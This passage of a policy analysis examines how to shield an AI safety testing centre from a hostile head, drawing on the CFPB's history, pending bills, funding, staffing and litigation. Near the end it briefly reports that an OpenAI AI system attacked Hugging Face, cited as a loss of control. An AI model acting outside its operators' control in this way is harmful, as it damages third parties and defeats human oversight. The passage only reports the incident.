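The companies the CFPB regulated wanted it weaker because it could sue them and order refunds. The US centre can do neither, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may benefit from a government test that finds a dangerous flaw before release or reassures customers. The centre is therefore unlikely to face the sort of lobbying campaign the CFPB faced, unless Congress gives it the power to delay or block a model.

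It depends on companies' cooperation in a way the CFPB does not. A bank cannot refuse a CFPB examination, but an AI company can decline to renew a voluntary agreement or offer only limited access. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to use outside evaluators, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the Associated Press story, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing. If companies can choose their own evaluators, a government tester with no legal powers and no published results may become easy to ignore.

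National security agencies are another source of support that the CFPB never had. Any government wants to know whether a model can help attack a power grid or design a chemical weapon, and whether a rival country's models are catching up. That may explain why Trump's administration kept the US centre in 2025 while it was trying to close the CFPB. But security agencies need the test results more than they need the centre, and the NSA could take over many of its tests. The government would then still learn about the dangers, but the public would probably hear less about them, and perhaps nobody would test for risks that matter little to intelligence officials.

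Redirection would also be harder to detect at a testing body. Court records show when the CFPB drops a lawsuit, and often how much money customers might have received. Outsiders have no such public record if a testing body drops a test or softens a finding. The CFPB's confidential examinations had the same problem, and much of what the public knows about them came from inspectors general and a lawsuit.

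The EU AI Office has real powers to lose, so the CFPB's history applies to it more directly. But a new US president can replace the CFPB's director within days, while the EU AI Office answers to the European Commission, which changes every five years. Each new Commission takes office after negotiations among 27 governments and a vote in the European Parliament, and it usually includes members from several parties. An abrupt reversal like the CFPB's in February 2025 is therefore less likely. It is easier to imagine a slower retreat, in which the Commission opens few cases because member states want to help European AI companies or avoid a trade dispute with Washington.

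## Which protections would help an AI safety body

A law requiring an AI safety body to test models and publish the results by fixed dates would probably protect it best. The CFPB's defenders did well in court where Congress had ordered a specific task, such as answering complaints, but could do little where it had let the director decide how much work to do. Money from outside the annual budget would help an AI body less, because a hostile head could decline to ask for it. In the United States, being led by a commission instead of a single head no longer offers much protection either.

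### Research on agency design

Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010), a law article from the year Congress created the CFPB, is about capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. Because the industry is organised and the public mostly isn't, most of the pressure on the agency comes from the industry. Barkow thought lawyers paid too much attention to formal independence from the president, and she identified five neglected features that could balance this pressure. The features she discusses include how an agency is funded and whether states can enforce the same law.

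*Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) places all agencies on a spectrum instead of dividing them into independent and executive ones. It concludes that a president may do anything to an agency within his constitutional powers unless a statute forbids it. Legislators who want to protect an agency therefore have to name the specific actions they fear. The 2010 law barred the Federal Reserve from interfering in the CFPB's cases and the White House budget office from rationing its money, but no clause expressly barred a director from requesting no funding.

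Soon after Barkow's article appeared, Metzger (2011) pointed out in *Designing Agency Independence* that the new consumer bureau would be an unusual chance to test such theories. Some critics have since treated the CFPB as a warning against insulation. All these works are about consumer finance or agencies in general, so the conclusions about AI bodies here are inferences from their arguments and from the CFPB's record.

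### A statute with dated duties

The CFPB's staff union argued that only Congress can close an agency it created, and the injunction the union won on that basis has prevented mass layoffs. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill to give the US centre a founding law, told a hearing that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that he also wanted such a law.

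How much a statute would protect the centre depends on its wording. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is a replacement text for Obernolte's bill, dated three days before the committee voted. Under it, the director "shall" evaluate American and foreign AI systems and set up a process for companies to volunteer for tests, among other duties. But it doesn't set how many models the director must test or by when, and the director "may" publish an evaluation or keep it private. An annual report to Congress must cover the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages, as well as dangerous new AI capabilities, but it need not give results for any particular model. A hostile director could probably comply with the law while evaluating only a couple of models a year and publishing none of the evaluations.

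The duty would have to be more specific for a court to enforce it. For example, the law could require the centre to publish a summary of its tests within 90 days of a major model's release, or an explanation of why it had not tested the model. Judges can check whether a document exists far more easily than they can decide how much testing is enough.

Such a duty has drawbacks. A full report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous, and companies that now volunteer their models might stop if they expected bad publicity. The committee's text protects companies by requiring their consent before the centre publishes any information they have provided. A law could keep that protection by requiring the centre to publish only which models it tested, when, and for which risks, which would still be enough to show that testing had stopped.

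Supporters would need to add the duty before the bill passes. Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, warned that reformers might wait "a very long time" for Congress to restructure existing agencies. The CFPB's supporters never got a second law to fix the gaps in the first.

### Money

Independent funding spared the CFPB from yearly budget fights, but it also gave opponents something to attack. A 2025 Congressional Research Service report lists several bills to restrict or end that funding. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, goes too far in concluding that the funding structure meant to protect the bureau has "proven its undoing". Vought stopped examinations and lawsuits without changing the funding law, and the administration dismantled USAID, which depended on ordinary appropriations.

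An AI body would need its own source of money. Some financial regulators charge fees, but if a body that tests by agreement did the same, it would depend on companies that could refuse to pay. A compulsory fee would need a statute and might lead companies that now support the US centre to oppose it.

Congress could more easily fund the centre for several years at once and require it to spend a minimum amount on testing. None of the current bills for the centre guarantees it money. Its budget has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and Obernolte's bill would only authorise more. Another bill, whose text is on Bill Sponsor, orders NIST to establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the duty would depend on Congress providing money each year.

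Congress can also protect an agency through the annual budget. In October 2026 a federal court in California ordered the Agriculture Department to stop spending appropriated money on a plan to close offices and move staff. Unions had argued that Congress forbade the reorganisation without its permission, according to *Federal Court Blocks 'Blatantly Illegal' Trump Effort to Restructure USDA*, from the progressive news site Common Dreams. Congress could similarly forbid the Commerce Department to spend money on moving or closing the AI centre. This would be easier to pass than a founding statute, because it could go into a spending bill that the president needs. But Congress would have to renew the restriction each year. The Agriculture Department's restriction had about two months left when the judge ruled.

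### The head of the body

The Obama administration originally proposed a commission to run the CFPB, with at least one seat for the head of a bank regulator, according to AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution*. A commission might have delayed Mulvaney by about a year, as one did at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss commissioners at once.

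A testing body might have a slightly better claim than a regulator to a head protected from removal. Chief Justice Roberts based the *Slaughter* ruling on the fact that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). A centre that only measures risks and publishes its findings has less power over anyone. *Seila Law* also left room to protect a subordinate official with narrow duties. If that exception survives, it might cover the head of a small unit inside NIST. No court has considered the argument for an AI body, and it would get weaker if Congress let the centre block a model.

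A commission would also have practical drawbacks. Five members would have to agree on tests that may need to finish within the 30 days before a model's wider release. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, says a new AI agency would probably have to take over work from existing agencies or coordinate with them. Britain has no equivalent of the *Slaughter* ruling, so Parliament could give the head of the British institute a fixed term and protection from dismissal, though a later majority could repeal both.

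Limits on acting heads eventually forced Vought out of the CFPB, but another ally of the president took over. Requiring Senate confirmation for the head of the US centre would impose the same limits, but could leave the post vacant for months while senators argue, a serious problem for an office that has already struggled to keep a director. A simpler rule would make the centre's most senior career scientist the acting head until the Commerce secretary appoints a permanent one. The law would have to exclude other choices explicitly, because Leandra English lost her early rulings partly because a clause failed to do so.

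### Staff

Civil service law and an injunction stopped the CFPB's leaders from laying off most of the staff, but hundreds left anyway. An AI body would lose staff more easily because its experts can earn much more at AI companies. Kratsios told Congress that he wants talented people to join the centre for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. The committee's text would let the Commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

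This would help with recruitment but could weaken job security. Someone on a two-year appointment has no right to stay when it ends, so a hostile head can decline to renew it. A mixed workforce would be safer, with temporary experts for new techniques and enough permanent staff to keep the test systems running. High pay could also become a target. One of the bills the Congressional Research Service listed would have moved the CFPB's employees to the ordinary federal pay scale, probably cutting their pay.

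Congress could also write a minimum number of employees into the law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument*, the government argued in the CFPB case that even sweeping staff cuts are lawful if Congress has not prescribed staffing levels or spending. Several judges asked what limits that argument would have. A fixed minimum would address the government's argument, but could force an AI body to keep people for work that software had taken over. It also wouldn't stop the body's head from leaving those people without useful work.

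### States and other countries

States protected consumers when the CFPB dropped cases, and they helped restore its funding because Dodd-Frank promised them data. They have no similar promise of data from AI testing in the United States. If a company gave the centre information, the committee's text would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This clause makes companies more willing to share secrets, but it gives state regulators less reason to defend the centre.

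Congress may also weaken the states' role. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a June draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said federal rules would have replaced safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Lau and colleagues, she has since been rewriting one of the resulting bills to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If her version passed, states could keep stricter rules when the federal government lost interest.

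Foreign institutes could keep testing if the American centre stopped. The committee's text would let the centre share information and exchange staff with them, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that would create an international coalition on standards and research. Shared test methods would survive a change of leadership in one country, and another government could publish findings that the American government would not. But the British institute needs companies' permission to test unreleased models, and American companies might withhold it under pressure from Washington.

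### Support from both parties

The US centre already has more bipartisan support than the CFPB has ever had. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill 29 to 0, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported more money. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the Senate bill. Lau and colleagues reported that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, which plans to advise Congress when an AI system fails.

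That support makes it less likely that a future Congress will repeal the centre's law or cut its budget. But it would not stop a president from neglecting the centre, just as support from both parties did not protect USAID. The support also came with concessions, since the committee's text gives the centre no regulatory power, leaves testing voluntary and makes publication optional. Terry Moe's 1989 theory would predict something like this, because opponents of strong regulation help to write a law that needs their votes. Despite the agreement in committee, none of the AI bills in Obernolte's package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

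### A hypothetical institute with a hostile head

Suppose an American testing institute has 200 staff and a yearly budget of $100 million, and a new president appoints a head who wants it to do as little as possible. The table compares what that head could do if the institute had no founding statute with what they could do if it had protections like those the CFPB has now. In both cases, the staff have ordinary civil service protection. The institute's figures are all hypothetical.

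| Time | No statute | CFPB-style protections |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Stop every test, cancel planned reports, rewrite the mission and withdraw from agreements with companies | Stop most tests, withhold optional reports and ask for no new money; staff could challenge an order to stop legally required work |
| Three months | Cancel computing contracts, let temporary experts go, move senior staff and begin layoffs | Do much of the same to work the law does not require; a court might block mass layoffs |
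| Two years | Close the institute, or keep its name and give it other work | Leave about 122 staff and $37 million a year, with the required reports in their shortest form |

The figures in the last cell come from the CFPB, which lost 39 percent of its staff in 18 months and asked for 37 percent of its 2024 funding in fiscal 2026. Cuts of that size would shrink a testing institute's budget for running tests much more than its staff. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, the institute starts with $60 million for computing, contracts and other non-staff expenses, and has less than $13 million after the cuts. That is a fall of almost four-fifths, compared with two-fifths for staff.

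A supportive head who arrived after two years would still be better off with the statute, because the institute would have legal authority, some working systems and more than half its staff. Without a statute, the new government could recreate the institute with a memo, much as the Commerce Department created the original in 2023, but rehiring the experts would take far longer.

Requiring the body to publish every three months a list of the models it has tested would change this example more than independent funding would. The head could still do very little testing, but the public would find out within three months.

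### Who could sue if testing stopped

Almost nobody could sue today over the US centre ending its testing. A member of the public who fears a dangerous model has the same complaint as everyone else, and federal courts normally require an injury more specific to the person suing. Staff could contest being dismissed, but probably not being reassigned. A company that wanted its model tested might have a case if a statute entitled it to a test, but it might be reluctant to sue the government that decides whether it may release its models.

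States would have the best chance in court if the law entitled them to an AI safety body's test results. In their lawsuit over the CFPB's funding, they argued that a bureau without money would deprive them of "statutorily guaranteed access to data and systems" (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025). The bureau had received new money by the time Judge Aiken ruled, but she let the case continue because the dispute could recur, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*. By the same reasoning, an AI safety body might not be able to end a lawsuit by running a few tests before the judge ruled.

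If the law required the institute to publish its reports, researchers, journalists and voters could sometimes sue to get them. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed a group of voters to sue because a federal agency's decision had denied them information that they said the law made public. They had a concrete use for the information, which was evaluating candidates. An organisation that used the institute's reports to advise hospitals or power companies could make a similar argument. But the committee's text makes publication optional, so the organisation would have no right to the reports and probably no case.

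### The case against insulation

RealClearMarkets' *The CFPB Is a Failed Experiment In One-Sided Anti-Business Policy* (2025), an opinion article, argues that trying to make an agency immune to capture is a "recipe for regulatory overreach and political backlash". The US centre gives this some support, since it had almost no legal protection and the administration kept it in 2025. But the centre also had no power over companies, and the administration found its security tests useful. Protections that put an official or a budget beyond politicians' control are the most likely to provoke an attack. A duty to publish a list of tests takes little power away from a president and would be awkward to campaign against.

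A fixed list of duties could also become outdated quickly. The committee's text of June 2026 lists seven security threats, including stolen models and attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. It does not include AI systems that act outside their operators' control. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and Obernolte cited the "loss of control" as a reason to strengthen the centre. The text lets the director evaluate other risks, but a hostile director could evaluate only the seven listed.

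Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent testing of AI, opposes writing a single test method into law. It favours one legal standard on catastrophic risk, with competing testers who improve their own methods. A similar division would suit a government institute. Congress could set the duty to test and publish in law, and scientists could choose the tests, provided they also published their methods.

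The committee's text tries to keep the law from becoming outdated by making all of it expire five years after it passes. This would force Congress to reconsider the law, but it would also help the centre's opponents, because repealing a law normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, while 41 senators could block a renewal. A compulsory review every few years, without automatic expiry, would bring the mandate back to Congress with less risk to the centre.

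Others worry about democratic control. White (2024), a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told a House committee that the CFPB had been "doubly unconstitutional" because neither the president nor Congress's power over spending could restrain it. The Supreme Court had already agreed with him about the president, but it upheld the CFPB's funding a month after he testified. His concern applies less to testers who cannot punish a company, because politicians still decide what to do with the results. But choosing which risks to measure is partly a political decision. Both the American and British governments dropped subjects from their institutes' work, and voters who agreed with those decisions could reasonably have objected if protected experts had kept studying those subjects.

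A new government may also be right to change course. A test can turn out to measure nothing useful, or an institute can spend too much on a risk that has receded, so a law should not preserve every test that an earlier government liked. It could require the head of the safety body to give Congress written reasons and perhaps 60 days' notice before ending a major testing programme, except in an emergency. A government with a good reason could still end the programme after the notice period, and Congress would have time to object before the experts left.
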